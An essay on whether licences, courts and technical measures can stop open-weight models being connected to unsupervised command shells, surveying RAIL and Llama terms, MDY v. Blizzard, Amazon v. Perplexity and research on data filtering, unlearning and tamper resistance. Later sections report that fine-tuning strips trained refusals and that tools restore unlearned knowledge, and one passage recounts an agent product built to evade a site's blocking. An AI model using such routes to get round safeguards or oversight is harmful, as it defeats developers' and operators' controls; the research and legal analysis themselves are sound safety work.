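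OpenRAIL-M also lacks an express right to end the copyright licence when somebody breaks the use restrictions, and it calls the grant "irrevocable". BigCode's licence follows the same pattern but makes compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants", which could matter in court. Meta's and Google's licences, discussed below, let the company terminate after a breach and require the user to delete the model.

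### How many models carry such terms

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. Part of the rise came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which used a RAIL licence. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads, behind three families of licence that usually contain no use restrictions.

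A year later the share had halved, even though the new count seems to include more kinds of restrictive licence than the earlier one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model listings, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These percentages must refer to the licensed models, which would put the number of RAIL models at nearly 80,000. The paper describes adoption as growing, which is true of the number of RAIL models but not of their share.

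Most models on the site have few users, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, give a useful view of the popular ones. They studied the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found a usage policy for 21.2% of them, while 61.4% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Someone who dislikes one model's restrictions can therefore choose from many others.

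The 2025 paper's other study shows which restrictions developers choose for their own licences. In March 2024 McDuff and colleagues opened a website that assembles a RAIL licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. In 14 months its users generated 308 licences, more than half for models and nearly half for source code. The most popular optional clause, which bans deceiving people, appeared in 25% of the licences, and a ban on malware appeared in 19%. Clauses about activities that risk death or injury each appeared in 13% or 14%. The researchers suggest that users found it hard to imagine a text generator causing bodily harm, and expect such clauses to become more common as the number of robots grows.

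### Clauses that come near tools or autonomy

None of the 25 clauses on the website mentions a shell, a browser or any other tool, but several of the compulsory ones restrict autonomy. They forbid letting a system converse with a person on its own unless that person knows it is a machine and has consented. They also forbid fully automated decisions that create, change or end a binding obligation, and automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights unless there is disclosure and a chance to appeal.

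OpenRAIL-M has had a similar ban since 2022. It covers "fully automated decision making" that damages an individual's legal rights or "creates or modifies a binding, enforceable obligation". The ban was probably written with matters such as credit and state benefits in mind, but its wording is broader. Whether it applies depends on an action's legal effect, not on the tool used. On a literal reading, an agent that orders office supplies without asking anyone breaks the licence, because the order enters its owner into a contract of sale. If an agent wipes its owner's server by mistake, it makes no such contract and, as long as the act is lawful, breaks none of the licence's thirteen bans.

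Meta's terms for its Llama models come closest to restricting tools. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes a separate usage policy part of the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* mostly lists harms, as OpenRAIL-M does, but three of its provisions concern what a user connects or switches on:

- Users may not employ the model in the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery".
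- Users may not "interact with third party tools, models, or software designed to" produce unlawful content or engage in unlawful or harmful conduct.
- Users may not remove safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta".

The first of these names a class of machines, so connecting Llama to a crane would seem to break it even if the user had good reasons. But like the sample clause, it leaves borderline cases unclear. It appears under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, so a user could argue that it doesn't cover an agent that only reads a power station's maintenance log. The second mentions tools explicitly, but whether it covers a tool depends on what the tool was designed for, and the ordinary shell wasn't designed for crime. The third would help only if the model had a relevant function for Meta to disable, and the weights contain no separate shell function.

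A more recent policy aimed at automated systems is Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, which covers the AI company's published weights. It bans "automated (non-human) decisions" affecting an individual's rights in areas such as employment, housing, healthcare and insurance. A second provision forbids users to automate consequential medical, legal or financial decisions "without appropriate human oversight". The second provision seems to allow an automated loan decision that a person supervises, but the first might forbid it. Neither specifies how closely the person must supervise, and the sample clause's approval rule has the same weakness.

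The same policy forbids users to "circumvent, disable, or remove" measures in the model "or in any system built using them", which includes the harness. If a company builds an agent that asks for approval before each command, a user who removes that step may be in breach. But the sentence also mentions conduct that the policy prohibits, and it is unclear whether removing a safeguard for a harmless purpose would count. The policy does not require anyone to build the approval step, but a drafter who wanted the sample clause could start from this provision and add that duty. Thinking Machines Lab could add it even for models already released, because its policy allows updates at any time and treats continued use as acceptance, though someone working offline with an old copy might never see the change.

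Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. The terms for every version before Gemma 4 put the list of banned uses in a separate document. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues quoted a passage about content that promotes hatred, harassment or bullying, which resembles the corresponding passages in Llama's policy and OpenRAIL-M. Klyman also notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that Google's policy resembles the OpenRAIL licences.

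The plainest limit on autonomy in Klyman's survey is AI21 Labs' rule that no output of its hosted service could be "posted automatically (without human intervention)" to a public site where more than 100 people might see it. An open-weight licence could contain the same rule, but AI21 can at least see which accounts produce text in bulk, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot see this when others run the model themselves.

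### From use restrictions to commercial limits

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the older models, give Google the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes violates the agreement. OpenRAIL-M has nearly the same wording and also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right might have some effect against a hosting company, but Google has no way to remotely restrict a copy that runs offline. Whether a developer could build such a control into the weights is a technical question that no licence can settle.

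Google dropped these terms for its newer models and gave up little practical control by doing so. On 2 April 2026, it announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that Gemma 4 would come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. It said developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", and it hoped to attract people building "the next generation of open AI agents", among others. A clause restricting which tools a model may use would work against that aim.

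Other developers have both added and dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released the later R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues see these reversals as a sign that developers care about how people use their models but are unsure what the restrictions achieve.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tightened the commercial limits in its Kimi licences (Willison, 2026). The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large businesses to display the model's name. The K3 licence, published a year later, requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue cannot use Mistral's Devstral 2, a model built for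 coding agents, unless they obtain other terms. Meta has a similar rule for businesses with over 700 million monthly users.

These clauses show that an open-weight licence can regulate how a model is deployed as well as what it is used for. The licence for Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, went further than Kimi's and forbade anyone to offer the model through an API without permission. Limits on hosting are easier to enforce than limits on tools because a hosting company advertises its service, while a programmer who gives the model a shell on a laptop does not advertise it. Seven providers were already offering K3 on one public marketplace when Willison wrote about its release. A company with revenue above $20 million also has enough money to be worth suing.

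### What a restriction costs the developer

A developer that restricts use cannot properly call its model open source, because the standard definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, does not allow a licence to discriminate between fields of activity. Restrictions also cause practical problems. Contractor and colleagues point out that people who pass on code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, cannot add restrictions to it, and that company lawyers must examine every unusual term. They cite research suggesting that projects with permissive licences attract more contributors. Willison judged in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability for Meta, because competing models had become good enough that the licence's limits could decide which model people chose.

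In the European Union, the licence also affects a developer's legal duties. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Chae and colleagues specify that the model must have a "free and open-source license". A small developer that added a tool clause could therefore lose its exemption if regulators decided that the licence no longer qualified.

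The largest developers lose less by restricting use, because the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A limit on tools would matter most for these models, and their developers have to produce the documentation under any licence. The drawbacks of a restriction are therefore mainly commercial for them.

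Some developers try to avoid the drawbacks of a restrictive licence by publishing a usage policy beside a permissive one. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied. Most of these Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, and neither their licences nor their descriptions on Hugging Face refer to the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, lists all its conditions for redistribution and does not require users to accept anything further. Chae and colleagues conclude that it leaves no room for limits on use, and note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. If a developer published a rule against connecting a model to a command shell in this way, it would probably not bind users.

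### The enforcement record

Contractor and colleagues warned from the start that enforcing a licence requires the owner of the rights to be ready to sue or go to arbitration, and that an independent developer may be no match for a large corporation. In 2024 Klyman wrote that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing RAIL restrictions and that few people would be paid to try. He thought strict enforcement "near impossible" for models running on users' own machines. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described the clauses as untested in court. Developers do collect complaints, and Meta's policy, for example, gives an address for reporting violations, but this relies on somebody noticing the violation.

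Companies also publish little about how they enforce their terms outside court. Klyman cites a 2023 survey in which only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, even though some of the ten hosted their own models and had full access to the traffic. Developers may therefore have sent warning letters that were never made public, but a user deciding whether to obey a clause has almost no examples of anyone being penalised for ignoring one.

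McDuff and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the next step should be better tools for tracking whether users follow the licences. It has become fairly easy to find out which licence a model carries, because Hugging Face publishes each model's licence category and many licences share the same wording. Checking compliance is still hard. Programs that scan source code can detect that a project contains licensed material but not what the project does with it. The researchers propose public forums for reporting suspected violations. They also point to fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its behaviour, and watermarks, which mark its output, as techniques that could help to trace a model. They fear that without such tools people will become cynical about the licences and violations will increase.

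The proposal suits bans on content better than it would suit bans on tools. If someone floods a website with fake reviews, the text itself is the violation, and a watermark might link it to a particular model. But a coding agent sends its commands to a shell on a private machine, where outsiders can't check them for a watermark. Even when an agent acts in public, by publishing code or placing an order, the result doesn't show whether a person approved the commands behind it. A fingerprint could identify the model inside a public service but not the tools attached to it.

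Contractor and colleagues suggest that a licensor who expects trouble detecting violations should require annual audits or regular reports of use. An auditor can check a company's harness for a shell and an approval step far more easily than it can check the company's intentions, so a tool clause is easier to audit than a ban on purposes. This older method would work better, but it requires the licensor to know who the users are. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a developer that demanded a name and an annual inspection from every downloader would no longer be offering what most people mean by an open release.

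### Whether unenforced terms are worth having

Critics object that use restrictions burden honest users and have no effect on the rest. In the online discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher who worked on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text complained about the clause requiring users to disclose that a text is machine-generated. Such a disclosure would defeat the purpose of hiding the message. The drafters presumably did not mean to forbid this field of study. A clause restricting tools would unintentionally affect far more people, since running commands is an ordinary part of programming.

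Defenders answer that a licence can influence behaviour without a lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers who review the terms of any software before employees may use it, and Contractor and colleagues expect such organisations to monitor their own compliance to avoid litigation. Klyman agrees that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even when it is enforced inconsistently. Chae and colleagues add that usage policies can establish shared standards of conduct where legal remedies are impractical.

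This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under such licences, but nobody who had to obey them. Chae and colleagues list the effect on misuse among the questions still to be studied. The argument also relies on the terms being clear. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence of JSON, a common data format, which requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and note that most users can convince themselves they comply. A term such as "No shell with internet access" is much harder to explain away, so a company that wanted to comply would at least know what to do.

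However, most popular open-weight models have permissive licences, so a company whose lawyers objected to a tool clause could switch to Gemma 4 or Qwen and keep its agents' shell access. The clause would then reduce the developer's market share without changing the number of unsupervised agents. It could have more effect if the restricted model were clearly better than the permissively licensed ones, or if most leading developers adopted the same wording. McDuff and colleagues have urged developers since 2024 to standardise their clauses, mainly to avoid confusing users, but developers have not moved towards a common list in their 2026 releases.

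A licence term can still give hosting sites a reason to act. Chae and colleagues propose that sites such as Hugging Face remove or hide models repeatedly linked to misuse, and a breach of the licence would be a simple ground for doing so. Under a tool clause, a developer could ask the site to take down a package that combined its model with a harness that runs commands without approval. This would make the most convenient versions harder to find, but anyone with the weights and a few dozen lines of code could still assemble the same agent.

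## The World of Warcraft bot ruling and what courts would do with a tool clause

Courts have said little about AI licences. The nearest precedent for a tool clause is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The court considered whether Blizzard could use the terms of its game World of Warcraft to stop players from connecting software that played the game for them. Blizzard won only where it controlled the servers. The developer of a downloadable model has no such servers, so it would be in a weaker position.

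### The bot and the ban

World of Warcraft had ten million subscribers at the time of the ruling. Players installed a program on their own computers and connected it to Blizzard's servers. They had to accept a licence for the program and separate terms of use for the online service. In March 2005 Michael Donnelly, a player and programmer, wrote Glider, a bot that moved the mouse and pressed the keys so that a character advanced while its owner was away. His company, MDY, began selling it that summer for $15 to $25.

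Glider controlled the licensed game from outside, without copying or changing its code. An agent harness instead lets a licensed model control other programs, but in both cases the licensor objects to what the user connects to the licensed software.

The terms of use forbade players to "create or use cheats, bots, 'mods,' and/or hacks". When Donnelly wrote Glider, the terms had mentioned only "cheats" and "unauthorized third-party software", and the court thought it unclear whether those words covered a bot. In September 2005 Blizzard introduced Warden, a program that searched for bots, and used it to ban most Glider users. MDY changed Glider to avoid detection and charged $5 a month for extra protection. By September 2008 it had sold 120,000 licences for $3.5 million, while Blizzard was spending $940,000 a year answering complaints about bots. A district court entered a $6.5 million judgment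 against MDY and Donnelly and ordered MDY to stop distributing Glider. MDY appealed.

### Conditions and promises

Blizzard based its copyright claim on the copy of a program that a computer makes in its working memory to run it. That copy needs the owner's permission, which Blizzard's licence gave. If the permission lapsed whenever a player switched on a bot, the copy would infringe Blizzard's copyright, and MDY would be liable for encouraging the infringement.

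Whether the permission lapsed depended on whether the bot ban was a condition or a promise, which lawyers call a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who breaks it is copying without a licence. A covenant leaves the permission in place, so anyone who breaks it has only broken a contract. Damages for breach of contract generally cover only the owner's actual loss. Under copyright law, the owner can also claim the infringer's profits, or instead claim up to $150,000 per work. The owner can also seek the seizure of infringing copies and sue people who never agreed to the contract.

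The Ninth Circuit held that the ban on bots was a promise rather than a condition, because nothing in the terms made the player's permission depend on obeying it. The ban appeared under the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but under Delaware law, which governed the terms, courts read an ambiguous provision as a promise where they can, because people can lose rights if they fail to meet a condition.

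Blizzard's infringement claim would have failed even with better wording, because the court also held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. It borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a licensee may make one copy of a book but may not read the last ten pages. A licensee who made a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but one who read the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright gives the owner no control over reading. Playing with a bot likewise only breaks the contract. Running any software copies it into memory, so the court feared that a different rule would let owners treat "any disfavored conduct" as infringement.

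### What remained of Blizzard's case

Blizzard did win under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids selling technology for getting around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Warden scanned a player's computer before it could connect and kept checking during play. The court considered the parts of the game separately and found that Warden did not control access to the code, pictures and sounds, because players could open those on their own disks without going through Warden. It cited an earlier case about printer software, which compared such a measure to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door.

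The live game was different, because players could reach it only through Blizzard's servers and Warden. Selling a version of Glider that evaded Warden was therefore unlawful, and the court upheld an injunction on that ground. It did not matter that Warden could be evaded. Blizzard might have lost this point in the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals and applies this part of the law only where the evasion has some link to copyright infringement.

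Blizzard also kept a claim that MDY had wrongly induced players to break their contracts. The court found that MDY knew about the contracts and had deliberately interfered with them, but left for trial whether MDY's conduct was improper. MDY had evidence that it began selling Glider before Blizzard explicitly banned bots, and that the program let people with limited motor skills play.

### Jacobsen v. Katzer

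Two years before the Glider ruling, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the Federal Circuit allowed the programmer Robert Jacobsen to enforce free-software terms through copyright. Jacobsen distributed model-railway software under the Artistic License, which let anyone copy, modify and distribute the code on certain conditions (Stanford CIS, 2008). Katzer used some of the files without describing the changes or including the licence information. The trial judge had seen at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

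The Federal Circuit, applying Ninth Circuit law, disagreed. The licence granted its rights "provided that" the user met its conditions, and the legal blog Filewrapper notes that California contract law treats those words as creating a condition. *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, a summary by the law firm Brooks Pierce, explains that this mattered for an injunction because courts in the Ninth Circuit then presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, but not that breach of contract did. The Ninth Circuit dropped the presumption in 2011, so even a copyright owner must now prove such harm.

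A developer can easily word a tool clause as a condition by writing "provided that", and BigCode's licence already makes its use restrictions a condition. But Katzer broke the terms by modifying and distributing files, which copyright controls. A user who connects a model to a shell does neither, so under the Glider ruling the clause would still be a contractual promise rather than a condition.

Narrower clauses might do better. The licence could permit people to distribute the weights provided that they do not package them with a harness that runs commands without approval. It could also permit fine-tuning, except to make the model better at unsupervised shell work. Both clauses regulate acts that copyright normally reserves to the owner, but neither would affect a user who downloads the unmodified model and a harness separately.

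### The sample clause on a downloaded model

Suppose a developer publishes weights under a licence that contains the sample clause, and a programmer connects the model to a shell that runs commands without approval. A lawyer for the developer would first ask whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights.

Henderson and Lemley think probably nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and concluded that a person who only writes a prompt is not the author of the result. Training seems similar, since developers choose the data and the method but the training process sets the billions of values. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

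Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though they are also long strings of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas the weights do not come from any such text. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because most developers do not own that data and collecting whatever is on the internet takes too little creativity. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law.

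Litigation could have tested their prediction in 2023, when Meta sent copyright notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

Whether the weights have a copyright matters little for the sample clause, because connecting them to a shell would not infringe it. If they have none, the developer also loses the narrower clauses on packaging and fine-tuning. The anti-circumvention claim that Blizzard won would fail either way, because the weights are stored on the user's own disk, as the game's code was. Even the host of a model could struggle to win the same claim, because the live game was a copyrighted audiovisual work, whereas Henderson and Lemley argue that developers have no copyright in their models' output.

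The developer would therefore have to rely on contract and show that the programmer agreed to one. World of Warcraft players had to accept the terms before they could play. A programmer who clicks "accept" on the developer's own download page is in much the same position. Someone who gets the files from a colleague or an unofficial copy may never have seen the terms.

Even an accepted contract may not be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley point out that some American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free. This is a serious problem for terms that stop people from copying weights or training rival models on a model's output, but less of a problem for a tool clause, which restricts what people connect to a model rather than what they copy. A developer could also cite the Glider ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law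 did not displace Blizzard's claim that MDY had induced players to break the bot ban. The court reasoned that the contractual rights behind the claim were not equivalent to those of a copyright owner, and noted that three other appeals courts had also let parties enforce contractual rights.

A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so the clause becomes harder to enforce as the model is passed on. OpenRAIL-M requires distributors to pass the restrictions on, but this helps only if they comply. When a hosting company does so, its customers have at least made a promise to the company. The developer can sue a company that doesn't comply, but that company's customers have promised nothing. Copyright would normally fill this gap, because anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, but it can't if the weights are unprotected.

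The developer might instead sue whoever wrote the harness, as Blizzard sued MDY. To win, the developer would have to prove that users had accepted the licence, and that the harness's author knew about those contracts and deliberately induced users to break them. Glider had no use apart from World of Warcraft, and MDY's website told customers that they would be breaking Blizzard's terms. But the author of a general-purpose harness may not know which models people run in it, let alone what the licences say.

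If the developer catches a programmer who accepted the clause and broke it, contract damages would cover only the developer's own loss. The developer of a free model loses little or nothing when someone gives the model a shell, and if the agent wipes another company's server, that company suffers the loss. Blizzard, by contrast, could point to lost subscriptions and the cost of handling complaints. A court might order the programmer to stop, but the developer would have to show why money was not an adequate remedy, and the order would not affect other users.

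By 2024 developers had not sued even over far worse breaches. People have used openly available image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the models' licences almost universally prohibit. The lawsuit that Henderson and Lemley cite was brought by San Francisco's City Attorney against the owners of websites that offered such images. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. They also see an advantage in weak terms, because companies use the same documents to suppress competition and discourage research.

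### When the owner of the tool forbids agents

Many tools have owners, who can try to keep agents out whatever the model's licence allows. Amazon tried this with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

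Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in the store, and told the company again afterwards. Perplexity decided not to have the browser signal when an agent was in use, which would have let Amazon block the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

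Amazon won an initial ruling on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that she barred the company from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on a 2016 case in which a company had kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Her order never took effect because, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the appeals court suspended it on 16 March, one day before it was due to start.

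On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Only a person or an organisation can "access" a computer under the federal law, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool, so they concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with its help. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer but did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers.

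The court limited its ruling to the evidence before it. Perplexity might still be liable if different evidence showed that it controlled the Assistant more closely, and the court did not decide whether Amazon could bring other kinds of claim. The court added in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September, Amazon had filed an amended complaint in the district court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon now alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something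 that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts. This could matter because the August ruling depended on how the judges understood the system to work. The case continues in the district court without the injunction that Amazon won in March.

The August ruling places responsibility for the connection on the user, as the sample clause does. Amazon could enforce a ban on agents against its own customers, but shops generally don't want to sue their customers. The Glider case suggests that Amazon could instead sue Perplexity for interfering with its contracts, if Amazon's terms forbid agents and Perplexity knowingly encourages shoppers to break them.

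Amazon also has practical advantages over a model developer. It has an account for each customer, runs the servers the agent must reach, and can try to block an agent without going to court, whichever model the agent uses. Blocking works imperfectly when agents don't identify themselves. By September, Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta.

This approach cannot replace the sample clause, because a shell on a programmer's own computer has no outside owner to object. It could cover a remote shell such as AWS's CloudShell, whose terms could require a person to approve each command. Such bans would protect shops, banks and cloud services that objected to agents, but users could still run whatever they liked on their own machines.

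### Holding the developer to its own promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state hold a developer to what it has published. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The dangers it lists include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a limit on unsupervised shell access would fit in such a framework. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish any general restrictions on its use.

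The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about following it. The effect of this penalty would depend on what the developer had promised. The state would have a case if the developer had promised to refuse any API request that gives the model an unsupervised shell and then accepted one. But a developer that had promised only to forbid such connections in its licence would keep its word by publishing the licence, even if every user ignored it.

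New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Neither law makes a user obey a developer's terms, because both impose duties on companies that develop frontier models, not on a programmer who downloads a model and connects it to a shell.

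Another Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, shows how a legislature could bind the user. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, a company that licenses out its AI system must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A similar law could require a tool clause and give it statutory force. But the 96 hours begin only when the company learns of the breach, and the developer of a downloadable model may never find out.

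## Attempts to build limits into downloadable weights

A developer that can't count on the courts could try to build the limit into the model. Google's older Gemma terms reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but nothing in the weights lets Google do so. Researchers have instead tried to keep some control by leaving knowledge out of a model, training it to withstand later changes, encrypting its weights, or marking it so that someone can recognise it later. Nearly all of this work concerns dangerous knowledge or stolen models, so its value for a tool clause mostly has to be inferred.

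### Why tools are a hard target

A model's weights don't determine whether the commands it writes are run. It can write the same text, `ls *.py`, for a beginner learning bash or for a harness that will run it. A developer could skip the training on tool formats, but harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent don't need that training. To keep the model out of a shell altogether, the developer would have to make it unable to write commands, and a model that writes good code can write commands.

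The sample clause makes this harder because it allows commands if the machine has no internet access or a person approves them, and the model, which receives only text, cannot check either condition. A developer might train it to produce commands only after a message confirming approval. But the harness writes that message and could add it every time, even without approval. A limit in the weights would therefore have to cover all commands, including those the clause permits.

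Unlearning is further training meant to remove something a model has already learned. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ToolDelete as the first method designed to remove the ability to use a particular tool. That might work for something narrow, such as one company's booking system, but a shell has too many substitutes. For example, a model that had lost the ability to use bash could still start a shell from Python.

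### Leaving knowledge out

The most successful attempt to limit an open-weight model removes material before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning certain facts in biology, which served as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of them to need further review. The stricter version of the filter discarded every other document. A milder version had a small classifier review the suspect documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

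The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. On the harder of two tests of the missing knowledge, these models scored at about chance, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

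O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the scarcity of good material to be the bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle does not exist for shell commands, because manuals, tutorials and working scripts are free and plentiful. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. Shell commands appear throughout the text that teaches a model to program, so a filter strict enough to remove them would ruin the model for coding.

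Even in biology, the protection depends partly on what the user connects to the model. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which a search tool could supply. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models fail even with the abstract. But none of the safeguards worked when the test combined further training with supplied text.

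Unlearning has a similar weakness. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), models that appeared to have lost some knowledge scored almost as well as unmodified models once both had tools such as web search. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found a less consistent pattern. Tools alone lowered its models' scores on the removed material, but also made them much worse at other questions, possibly because the search results contradicted what was left in the weights. Tools probably restore knowledge only if the model can still use them properly after unlearning.

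A ban on search tools would therefore matter more for a filtered model than for an ordinary one. It would still rely on users' compliance, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has such a search tool could use it without the model. They suggest that a provider hosting a filtered model might connect it to a database of sensitive research only for customers it trusts. The provider could enforce that limit because it would control both the model and the database.

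### Training a model to resist changes

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they could train it to refuse to issue shell commands in the same way. But anyone with the weights can remove the refusal through further training. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to prevent this, for example by simulating later modifications while the model is being trained.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. Five of the models had extra defences and were published by the researchers who devised those defences. The test scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. It counted only modifications that cut the model's score on a general benchmark by no more than 10%, since a model too damaged to be useful is less dangerous. For every model,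 including the five with extra defences, at least one modification raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the test measured refusals rather than tool use. But training a model not to write commands would be the same sort of safeguard, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to last longer. Claims of stronger resistance deserve some suspicion because, in a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of such defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

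Users can also remove a safeguard by accident. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary text unrelated to biology, whereas models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents might remove a built-in limit on commands without noticing.

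A distinction drawn by O'Brien and colleagues helps explain why these results differ. Filtering seems to prevent behaviour that depends on precise facts, but not propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without such facts. A tool clause involves both knowledge and propensity. The model must know commands to be useful for programming, so the developer can only work on its willingness to write them, which is what users can most easily change.

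### Encrypted weights and approved software

Encryption could let a developer control the harness directly, because the user never receives the weights in a usable form. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the hardware this requires. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that encrypts any data leaving the processor and keeps out other software on the same machine. An enclave can also prove to a remote party that it is genuine and runs the expected code, which is called attestation.

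*Amulet* (2025) uses a hardware enclave to protect a model on the user's own device. After the device passes attestation, the user downloads encrypted weights that only the enclave can decrypt. Because an ordinary graphics chip does most of the computing, the enclave masks the weights before the chip uses them and then unmasks the results. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using such hardware to tie a licence to one device, so that the licensee cannot move the weights to another.

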